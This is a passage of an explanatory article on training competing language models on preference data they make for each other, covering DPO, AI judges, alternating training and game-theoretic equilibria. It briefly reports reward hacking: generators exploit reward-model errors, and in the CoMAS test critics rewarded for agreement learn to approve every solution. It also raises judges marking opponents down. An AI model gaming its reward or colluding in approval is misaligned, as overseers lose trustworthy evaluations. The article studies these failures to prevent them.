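# Training two competing language models on preference data they generate for each other, and the risk of feedback loops

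## What preference data is and why models now produce it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It can then continue a passage but can't reliably answer a question, so developers train it further on questions with good answers. In the next stage, preference training, the model learns from comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same question and a judgment of which is better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people originally made the judgments.

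The comparisons that make up preference data often no longer come from people. In one family of methods, two language models produce them for each other. The models compete by writing answers or problems, one of them or a third model judges the results, and both learn from the outcome before the next round. This lets the supply of training data grow with computing power instead of human labour. The danger is a feedback loop, in which one model's errors become the other model's training data and return in the next round, possibly larger. It is easiest to see where this danger enters by looking first at the ordinary procedure, which trains a single model on human labels.

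### One preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The chosen poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow, Gleaming scales in water's glow". The rejected one opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks the rule with its first word. OpenAI's GPT-4.5-Preview wrote both poems. Lambert left the rule out of the prompt to get the rejected poem, then put it back for the finished pair. Nobody had to compare the poems to label them, because the label followed from how each was generated.

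Most requests contain no such rule, so somebody has to judge the answers. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe an early interface at the AI company Anthropic in which a person talks to the model, sees two possible replies and picks the more helpful and honest one. A large part of the method's appeal is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Askell and colleagues also found that models learned much better from comparisons than from imitating good examples on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as writing summaries. The advantage mostly vanished on tasks with only two outcomes, such as writing code that either passes its tests or fails them.

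"Chosen" means only "better than the other one". Both answers in a pair may be wrong.

### From pairs to scores

A preference pair compares only two answers, but training needs a way to evaluate any answer the model might write. The usual solution is a reward model, a second language model that learns from the pairs to give any answer a numerical score. A judge is any model that scores or compares answers, so a reward model is one kind of judge. The generator, often called the policy in papers, is the model that training is meant to improve.

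Scores and pairs connect through the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A lead of 2 points gives A an 88% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives 55%, little better than a coin toss. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The rule also puts every answer on a single scale, which leaves no room for circular tastes (A over B, B over C, C over A).

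To build a reward model, developers typically add a small output layer to a language model so that it returns one number, the score. For each pair of answers, they compute the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the chosen answer's score and $r_r$ is the rejected answer's, and adjust the model to lower it. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13 and the adjustment is small, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the adjustment is large.

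These scores are much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early chat model with downloadable weights, the reward model for helpfulness gave the higher score to the answer human annotators preferred in 63.2% of test pairs. The figure was 80.7% for pairs in which the annotators had found one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where they had seen almost no difference.

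### Training the generator

With a reward model in hand, the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process finds the reward model's mistakes, since an answer that scores well by mistake counts as much as one that deserves it. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the generator as it was before this stage:

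$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the generator's probabilities and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ those of the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart. This is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the generator does not produce only a few high-scoring answers.

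How much variety survives depends heavily on $\beta$. The exact solution of the problem above multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal generator produces the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 485 million, so the generator almost never produces the lower-scoring answer, even though the Bradley-Terry rule gives a 12% chance that people prefer it.

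Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to do away with the separate reward model. Read backwards, it expresses an answer's score through the generator's own probabilities: the score is $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so in the Bradley-Terry difference that term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which developers average over all pairs:

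$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_c - \beta \log \rho_r\big), \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}, \qquad \rho_r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The subscript $\theta$ denotes the generator's adjustable weights. The fraction $\rho_c$ measures how many times more likely the chosen answer $y_c$ is under the generator than under the reference model, and $\rho_r$ does the same for the rejected answer $y_r$. Multiplying their logarithms by $\beta$, which has the same role as in the KL penalty, gives each answer a score. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the scores into the probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high. Before the first update, both fractions equal 1, so the probability is 50% and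 the loss is 0.69.

Each update then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the generator currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

DPO has become popular because it is simple. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can lower the probabilities of both as long as the rejected one's falls faster. Lambert points out that this often happens in practice, which matters for self-generated data. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear in none of the pairs. Plain DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, and the generator adds no new answers during training.

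### Why labels go stale

In the standard procedure, people compare answers from the starting model. Training changes that model, and after enough updates it writes answers unlike any that the labellers saw, which is called distribution shift. The reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers, as people would judge it, levels off or drops.

Collecting more labels at the start does not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two reward models, one fitted as well as possible to the starting model's answers and the other to the current generator's. On current answers, the first can at best match the second and generally does worse, even with unlimited data, because no reward model captures human preferences exactly and each fits them best on the kind of answers it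 was trained on. In their toy problem, where the "answers" are points on a plane, the true reward rose at first, then fell as the generator moved out of the region that the reward model had learned.

A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compares the effect to the feedback loops of adaptive data analysis, where earlier results influence later analyses. In language models, symptoms of the effect include repetitive, long-winded or stylistically overdone answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. So a kind of feedback loop already exists with one generator and a frozen reward model.

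Fresh human labels on the generator's latest answers would repair the damage, and Meta collected such labels for *Llama 2*. Annotators delivered 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. Before each tuning round, the developers gathered new comparisons using the newest model, reasoning that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. Even so, one version trained only on its immediate predecessor's best answers got worse at composing rhyming lines. To remedy this, Meta brought back top answers from all earlier versions, but the report gives no figures for the improvement.

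Ackermann and colleagues looked for a cheaper method and chose to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those the current generator would be more likely to write. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human raters. With a one-billion-parameter generator, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6%. In a separate experiment with one run per method, standard training reached 59.6%, moving only the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest generator reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Most of the gain in that experiment therefore seems to have come without the corrected reward model. Reweighting also cannot show how labellers would judge kinds of answers they never saw.

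### From human labels to AI labels

That leaves new labels, and human ones are expensive. Lambert puts a single human comparison at about $1 or more in 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a label from a strong AI model at under one cent. At those prices, a collection the size of Meta's would cost at least $1.4 million from people and less than about $14,000 from a model. Human labels also take time to collect, and the generator keeps changing in the meantime. A small contract, around half a million dollars, can run for six weeks, and buyers of mathematics or coding data have to book labellers weeks ahead.

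The idea of using models instead of people is about as old as preference training for chatbots. In 2021, Askell and colleagues worried about the expense of human data and mentioned proposals in which models train or evaluate one another. Anthropic used a version of this in Constitutional AI in 2022. A language model received a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picked the answer that fit the principle better. Its picks became the labels. Others copied the approach widely once models such as GPT-4 and its contemporaries could judge answers consistently enough.

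A pipeline can now produce preference data without people. For its synthetic data, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses an eight-billion-parameter Llama-based model to write the answers and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to label them. Other pipelines keep people in a supporting role. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, gives its AI judges nearly the same guideline as its human annotators and shows them up to eight labelled pairs before each new one.

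By late 2026 this had become the normal way to make public preference data. Lambert writes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of pairs in which a leading model rated the outputs of other models. The leading companies have not made public the mix of human and AI labels behind their latest models, but Lambert reports that they still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

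*TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, reports how often AI judges and human annotators agree. Human annotators agreed with one another a little under 80% of the time. Humans and AI judges agreed around 80% of the time, and 90.33% in one case, so on this measure an AI judge is about as close to a person as another person is. But the AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which could reflect either consistency or a shared bias, and agreement rates can't distinguish the two. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This matters for training because random errors tend to average out over many pairs, while a shared bias does not.

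AI labeling also changes who decides which response is better. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places this decision with the judge model and whoever writes its instructions. The same review acknowledges that human judgments often came from a very small pool of annotators, some of them employees of the developer, so human labeling did not necessarily reflect broad public opinion either.

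In Constitutional AI and the pipelines that followed it, the labelling model is separate from the generator. Its weights stay fixed while the generator learns, so its biases do not change during training. Competing models that train on each other's output lose this separation, because the models being trained supply both the answers and the judgments.

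## How two models are trained in alternation

When two models train on each other's output, usually only one of them changes at a time. Published systems differ in many details, but most are variations on the following cycle, for two models A and B:

1. Freeze model A, so that its weights stay fixed, and save a copy of model B to serve as the reference model.
2. Give both models the same prompts and sample an answer from each. *Errors can enter the training data here, in the answers.*
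3. Show each pair of answers to a judge, in both orders, and record which answer wins. *Errors can also enter here, in the verdict.*
4. Store the winning answer as chosen and the losing one as rejected. If the two orders give different winners, drop the pair or count it as a tie.
5. Update model B on the stored pairs, for example with DPO.
6. Swap roles: freeze the updated model B, sample fresh answers and update model A in the same way.
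7. Start the next round from the two updated models.

The judge in step 3 can be a third model, one of the two competitors, or both competitors. Some systems replace the judge with a fixed rule about which answer counts as better.

### One prompt through a full round

Suppose the prompt asks why people on Earth always see the same side of the Moon. Model A answers that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle Earth. Model B answers that the Moon does not rotate at all, which is a common mistake. The judge, a third model, sees the two answers side by side and scores each out of 10. It has a position bias: it gives an extra point to whichever answer comes first. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

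| Shown first | Score for A's answer | Score for B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 8 | 5 |
| B's answer | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Each answer gets the extra point once, so the point doesn't affect the two-point gap between their averages. A's answer wins in both orders and becomes the chosen answer.

Model B now trains on this pair. Suppose the updates make A's answer three times as likely under model B as before, and B's own answer one fifth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the score gap in the DPO loss is $0.1 \times \ln(3/0.2) \approx 0.27$, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.57.

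Then the roles swap, and both models answer again. Model A repeats its answer. Model B, having dropped its earlier mistake, now writes that the Moon turns once per orbit because Earth's gravity slowed its spin until its rotation period matched its orbital period. A scores 8 and B scores 9 when A's answer comes first, and A scores 7 and B scores 10 when B's comes first, so B wins both times. Model A then trains on this pair, with its own correct answer as the rejected one, and learns to include the explanation.

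When two answers are close in quality, a judge's verdict can depend on their order. If A deserves 7, B deserves 6.5, and the judge adds a point to whichever comes first, A wins 8 to 6.5 when shown first and loses 7 to 7.5 when shown second. Real judges often contradict themselves this way. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge compared continuations of web text in both orders. It chose the text shown first 58.1% of the time, and its two verdicts agreed on only 77.3% of pairs.

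Systems handle the contradictions differently. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, keep only the consistent pairs for DPO. When they use reinforcement learning instead, an answer earns half a point for each order in which it wins. Either way, judging twice removes only position bias. A judge that favours long answers, or makes the same mistake about the Moon as model B, will do so in both orders.

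### Where errors get back in

If the judge had made the same mistake, model A would have been trained to answer that the Moon does not rotate. In the next round both models might give that answer, and no pair for this prompt would contain the correct one. Even a perfect judge could not fix this, because it can only choose between the answers it is given. When both are false, it chooses the less false one, and the model is trained to produce it.

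Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, set off a loop of this kind in a test with two models. In their full design, separate random draws pick the model that writes a solution, the model that criticises it, and the model that scores the solution in light of the criticism. The score $s$ runs from 1 (fatal mistakes) to 3 (correct, with nothing useful in the criticism). The solution earns $(s-1)/2$ and the criticism earns $(3-s)/2$, so whatever one gains the other loses. The scorer earns nothing and is penalised only if the format is invalid.

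The researchers then removed the separate scoring step. The critics' judgments set the solver's reward, and critics received more reward for agreeing with one another. Average reward rose from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1.0 because the models had learned to approve every solution. They ended up scoring lower on benchmarks than the untrained model.

In the full design, the reward stayed near 0.5, which Xue and colleagues present as a sign of stability. This is weak evidence, because two rewards that always add up to 1 will average 0.5 whatever the models learn. Benchmark scores are more informative. With four copies of a three-billion-parameter model, they rose by 0.7 to 2.2 points when the trained models answered alone.

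### Who opposes whom

"Adversarial" means different things depending on who writes, who judges and who supplies the prompts.

In one arrangement, a generator trains against a learned judge. The judge in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) trains to score reference answers above the generator's latest ones, while the generator trains to close that gap by raising its own scores. Two models can also learn together without being opponents. Xu and colleagues train one model to write a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and another to apply it, and both earn a reward when the verdict matches a label from an existing dataset.

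Two generators can also compete with a third model as judge, so that a win for one is a loss for the other. In *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), only one side learns, because its opponents are frozen models. Both sides learn in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026), where one model plays the coach and the other plays the client. The client trains on the coach's preferences with the sign reversed, so the client remarks that lead to worse coaching become the chosen ones.

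A task writer and a solver compete over the prompts. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, write their contest as

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big]$$

where $\mu$ is the task writer, $\pi$ the solver and $r$ the reward model's score. The solver trains to make the whole expression large and the task writer to make it small. The term $R_{\mathrm{div}}$ is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones, so the task writer gains from variety as well as difficulty. Without such a term, the best strategy for the task writer would be to produce, over and over, the one prompt that the solver handles worst.

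One model can also fill both roles, writing several answers and then judging them, as in self-rewarding models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a recent case in which a small Gemma model writes eight answers to each prompt and compares all 28 pairs in both orders, making 56 judgments. Because the two roles share weights, every update also changes how the model judges. The term "adversarial" hardly applies here, since the answers compete with one another but no part of the system has an opposing goal.

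That leaves two models that each judge the other's answers.

### Two models that judge each other

In the fully symmetric case, both models answer, each judges the other's answers, and both train on the resulting preference pairs. There are few published examples, and the closest ones all differ from this description in some way.

Jiang, Ding and colleagues' (2025) *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* is the closest method that uses duels. It starts from ten versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on different data. For each prompt, two of them write answers and the other eight score both out of ten. The winning and losing answers form a preference pair, and at the end of the round all ten models train on all the pairs with DPO. Every model judges its rivals at some point, but the method needs at least three models because the two in a duel never judge it.

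The eight scores count unequally. If judge $k$ has reputation $R_k$ and gives answer $i$ the score $s_i^{(k)}$, the verdict rests on the weighted average

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{\sum_k R_k\, s_i^{(k)}}{\sum_k R_k}$$

A model gains reputation by winning duels. This creates a second feedback loop inside the first, since a model that wins because its peers share its flaws gains influence over later labels. The correlation between reputation and task performance averaged only 0.21, but the reputation weights still seem to be useful. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the reputation updates, the best model's score for following instructions fell from 7.12 to 6.17 out of 10, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81.3% to 76.5%.

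Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, train three models that answer questions about images on preference data the models generate and score themselves. Each model writes 15 answers per question, and all three score every answer without access to a correct one. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores become the preference pair, and all three models train on it. Over three rounds, their average scores on 15 benchmarks rose from about 48 to about 57. Most of the gain came in the first round (5 to 7 points per model), and the third added less than one point. Excluding each model's scores for its own answers changed little, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to the judge not being told which model wrote each answer.

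*Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains two models with different scientific strengths, which take turns as student and tutor. It uses no preference pairs. The student answers a question, the tutor writes a short critique, and the student trains to imitate what it would have written if it had seen the critique and one of its own verified correct answers. The models swap roles after a fixed number of updates. All three pairs of models improved in both of their subjects.

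Besides using verified answers as an outside signal, the scheme limits which models may give feedback. A tutor gives none in a round if its shortfall against the better model, summed over the two subjects, is too large, because critiques from such tutors turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as critiques from reliable tutors. The models' initial test scores suggest that this rule would have excluded one tutor at the start in two of the three pairs, so even in this scheme the teaching may have begun in only one direction.

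Other schemes train several models without having them judge each other. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), the models share answers and the rewards those answers earned, but neither model sets the rewards.

Strict two-model judging may be rare because rewards can distort the judge's verdicts. If a verdict affects the judge's own standing, training can reward the judge for marking its opponent down. If agreement is rewarded, the two models can drift into approving everything. Xue and colleagues avoid the first problem by giving no reward for scoring. But they assign each role at random, so with two models, the scorer judges its own solution half the time.

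### Labels, timing and anchors

Labels can also come from a fixed rule instead of a judge's verdict. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a task writer produces a question and a hint. The solver answers once with the hint and once without, and the answer written with the hint is automatically marked as chosen. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge in a similar way, ranking the solver's answer above the task writer's attempt at the same problem. Such rules keep a judge's tastes out of the labels, but they can mislabel answers. If a misleading hint makes an answer worse, the rule still marks that answer as chosen.

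Developers also decide how long each model stays frozen. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* gives each model a full pass through the data before switching, while *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains an answering model alongside a rubric writer, updates both in turn within every training step. Zheng and colleagues update each model against the previous round's opponent, which amounts to updating them simultaneously. The usual objection to simultaneous updates is that each model has to adapt to an opponent that is also changing.

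Xu and colleagues make that objection and also prove that the rubric writer's training signal is noisier than the judge's, under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' updates. When the rubric is frozen, the judge's signal varies only with whether its verdict matches the label, while the rubric writer's signal also varies from one rubric to the next. The theorem compares the two halves of the alternating schedule with each other, so it is a good argument for training the judge first but does not show that alternating is better than updating both models simultaneously.

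A model's opponent can be frozen, still in training, or drawn from a pool of models. A pool lets developers match opponents by strength. Jiang and colleagues pick an opponent at random with 60% probability and otherwise choose one of the five closest in reputation. Removing the random picks hurt performance more than removing the matching on all four datasets tested, so having varied opponents may matter more than having closely matched ones.

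The last choice is how to keep each model close to its starting point. Xue and colleagues apply a KL penalty against a fixed reference model, typically the original one. Huang and colleagues use a new snapshot from the start of each round as the reference, as in step 1 above, and Hernandez and colleagues use a variant of DPO that has no reference model. A snapshot limits how far a model moves in one round but not in total. If each round can double the probability of some rare phrase, ten rounds can multiply it by 1,024.

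### Why an opponent might produce better pairs

Using two models can produce more informative preference pairs than sampling one model twice. Two samples from one model tend to share a style and fail in the same places. If they are identical, which is rare, their terms in the DPO loss cancel and the pair provides no training signal. Another model can supply a correct answer, or at least a different mistake.

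Jiang and colleagues tested this by comparing a pool of ten copies of one model with a pool of ten different models. Both pools included the best initial model. The varied pool did 18.5% better, averaged over three datasets. After the first round, the ten different models scored 0.178 on a measure of how much answers differed in meaning, compared with 0.129 for a single self-rewarding model sampled ten times. By the final round, training every model on the same pairs had removed most of this difference, and the scores were 0.142 and 0.134.

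Hernandez and colleagues also found that choosing among one model's answers worked less well than choosing among the whole panel's. But the panel supplied 45 candidates and the single model 15, so part of the difference may come from the larger number of candidates.

The opponent's strength matters as well as variety. If one model wins 95% of its duels, each result is largely predictable and carries about 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an even match. Zhao and colleagues, among others, argue for well-matched opponents for this reason. A very strong opponent may also write answers so unlike the learner's own that the learner cannot easily learn to write similar ones.

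Huang and colleagues act on a similar worry. They measure how much a hint $h$ changes the solver's view of the answer $a$ that it wrote to question $q$ without the hint:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, or word pieces. A $\delta$ of 0.5 means that the hint cuts the probability of a typical token to about 61% of its original value. The task writer trains to make $\delta$ large, because a large value suggests a hard question and a useful hint. When training the solver, however, the researchers discard the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$. They argue that pairs with large gaps teach only obvious differences and can destabilise DPO.

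Judges are least reliable on close pairs. On near-ties, the Llama 2 reward model did little better than chance. Matching opponents more evenly makes each correct label more useful, but it also makes wrong labels more common.

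## Whether the competition settles, in theory

Two models that train against each other may reach a point where neither can gain by changing, or they may keep changing in response to each other indefinitely. Game theory can predict which will happen, but only under assumptions that real training at best approximates.

### The preference game

Take a fixed judge, and let $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ be the probability that it prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$. This probability and its reverse add up to 1. When model $\pi$ plays against model $\pi'$, its win rate is

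$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Each model tries to raise its own win rate, and whatever one gains the other loses. Subtracting one half from each win rate makes the two payoffs add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training language models towards a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Both players have the same options and the same goal, so there is an equilibrium in which both use the same model, $\pi^*$, called a Nash equilibrium policy.

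A Nash equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any opponent. It wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. No other model can do better against $\pi^*$ than that copy does, because otherwise a player could gain by switching to that model, and $\pi^*$ would not be an equilibrium.

The equilibrium can still be very narrow. If one answer beats every other, even by 51 to 49, the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time. It has to mix several answers only when every answer loses to at least one other.

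### Preferences that go in a circle

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking for the best way to spend a Sunday. The answers are outdoor activities (A), reading a book (B) and watching TV (C). Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time.

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
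| C | 80% | 20% | 50% |

If the opponent always answers A, the best response is to always answer C. The best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A, so the model returns to A after three updates. Each version beats the one before it 80% of the time. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see what looked like large, steady improvement forever.

The cycling stops when both models give the three answers equally often. Against an opponent that always answers A, this mixture has a 50%, 80% or 20% chance of winning, each a third of the time, which averages to 50%. The same is true against B and C, so no opponent can win more than half the time, and the mixture is the equilibrium.

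Group preferences can be circular even if every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, each answer beats the next by two to one. But consistent individuals can't produce a circle in which each answer beats the next 80% of the time. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200, and here they add up to 240. Some individuals must therefore have circular preferences, as a judge model might if it weighed different qualities in different pairs.

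A single score per answer cannot represent preferences in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time, because A would have to score both above and below C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% chance of winning requires a lead of about 1.39 points. If A leads B by that much and B leads C by that much, A leads C by 2.77 points and should beat it 94% of the time, but it wins only 20%. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs assigns the answers equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pair.

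If the training data lack comparisons for one of the pairs, the ranking depends on which pair is missing. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) points out that the reward model ranks A first if A and C are never compared, and that other gaps would put B or C first. The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when the preferences don't form a circle. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) notes that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 77.8% of the time, though the actual rate may be different.

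Equilibrium policies are also less sensitive to small changes in who is judging. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people of almost equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. A generator that maximises a reward model's score always gives one answer, and it switches to another if one group grows from just under a third of the population to just over. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases. Pásztor and colleagues consider this randomness a drawback where users need consistent answers.

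### The latest model or the average of all rounds

A convergence proof may show that the latest model approaches the equilibrium, or only that the average of all rounds does. Using the average means saving the model from every round and picking one at random to answer each prompt. In the Sunday example, three successive models answer A, C and B. Each loses 80% of the time to some opponent, but picking one of the three at random gives exactly the equilibrium. Developers normally deploy the latest model, so a guarantee about the average is little use to them.

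The best-known methods guarantee different things:

| Method | What converges | Which game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback (Nash-MD algorithm) | Latest model | Altered by a KL penalty |
| Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) | Average of all rounds | Original |
| Direct Nash optimization (DNO) | Average of all rounds | Original |
| COMAL | Latest model | Original, under a strong condition |

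*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, in which the model plays against its own previous version. The ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$ and rescales, where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\eta$ sets the step size. Answers that often beat the current model become more common. These steps are smaller than a full best response, but they can still cycle. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on three answers that beat one another in a cycle, with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. SPPO and repeated rounds of DPO both spiralled away from the equilibrium.

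DNO (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) has a similar ideal update. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and set out what its theory covers. The average converges, and each exact update produces a model that wins at least half the time against its predecessor. The second guarantee may be worth little, since in the Sunday example every model beats its predecessor but none makes progress.

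The practical version of DNO has neither guarantee. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o rated five sampled answers and one of its own. They used DPO to train on pairs with a large enough gap in ratings, and kept the model from the third and last round. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o also judged this test.

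Two further tests, each based on single runs, suggest where the gain came from. Removing GPT-4o's own answers from the training data cut the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, so more than half of the improvement over the starting model depended on text from a stronger outside model. Training without pairs saved from earlier rounds gave a win rate of 35.0%, compared with 44.9% for a matched run that used them. Reusing old pairs is perhaps the closest that training comes in practice to averaging over rounds.

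### What the KL penalty changes

Nash-MD makes the latest model converge by changing the game. Both players pay for moving away from a reference model:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty. The altered game has exactly one equilibrium. In each round, the model trains against a blend of itself and the reference model, which damps the circling.

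But the equilibrium of the altered game can lose to some opponents more than half the time in the original game. Suppose that in the Sunday example the reference model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With $\tau = 0.1$, the altered equilibrium is about 47% A, 12% B and 41% C. An opponent that always answers C beats it about 61% of the time.

Convergence may also be slow. Munos and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the KL divergence between the altered equilibrium and the latest model is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau = 0.1$, this bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, while published training runs often stop after three. The bound is a worst case, and actual convergence may be much faster.

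In a summarisation experiment judged by a large language model, Munos and colleagues found that blending a little of the reference model into the opponent helped. A model trained against a blend with a weight of 0.125 on the reference beat one trained only against itself 59% of the time, and one trained only against the reference 84% of the time. As a substitute for storing every round's model, they also tried a running average of the model's weights, which takes less storage. The averaged model beat the latest one 66% of the time in one setting and 48% in another.

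COMAL is designed to keep the stability of the penalty without its distortion. It solves the altered game, at least approximately, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the original game's equilibrium never increases from one stage to the next, and that the latest model converges to an equilibrium of that game. In their three-answer test, COMAL was the only method that reached an equilibrium.

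The proof requires an equilibrium that gives some probability to every answer the starting model can write. Each of those answers must then win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. That is reasonable when the only possible answers are three ways to spend a Sunday. But language models give some probability to almost any text, including nonsense, so the condition fails if the judge scores nonsense lower. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the latest model converges quickly under a different algorithm, but the proof requires the same kind of equilibrium.

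Liu and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for 18 rounds, and COMAL's final model beat each competing method's model at least 60% of the time. The judge used in training also scored these contests. Two of the competing methods had deteriorated rapidly from the seventh round under a weak KL penalty. COMAL's penalty became 50 times stronger after the sixth round, and no competing method had the same schedule, which may explain part of COMAL's advantage.

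### Letting one model move first

Leader-follower (Stackelberg) games deal with circular preferences by fixing the order of moves. The leader answers first, and the follower sees that answer before writing its own. In Pásztor and colleagues' version, the follower tries to beat the leader's answer, and the leader tries to give one that is hard to beat.

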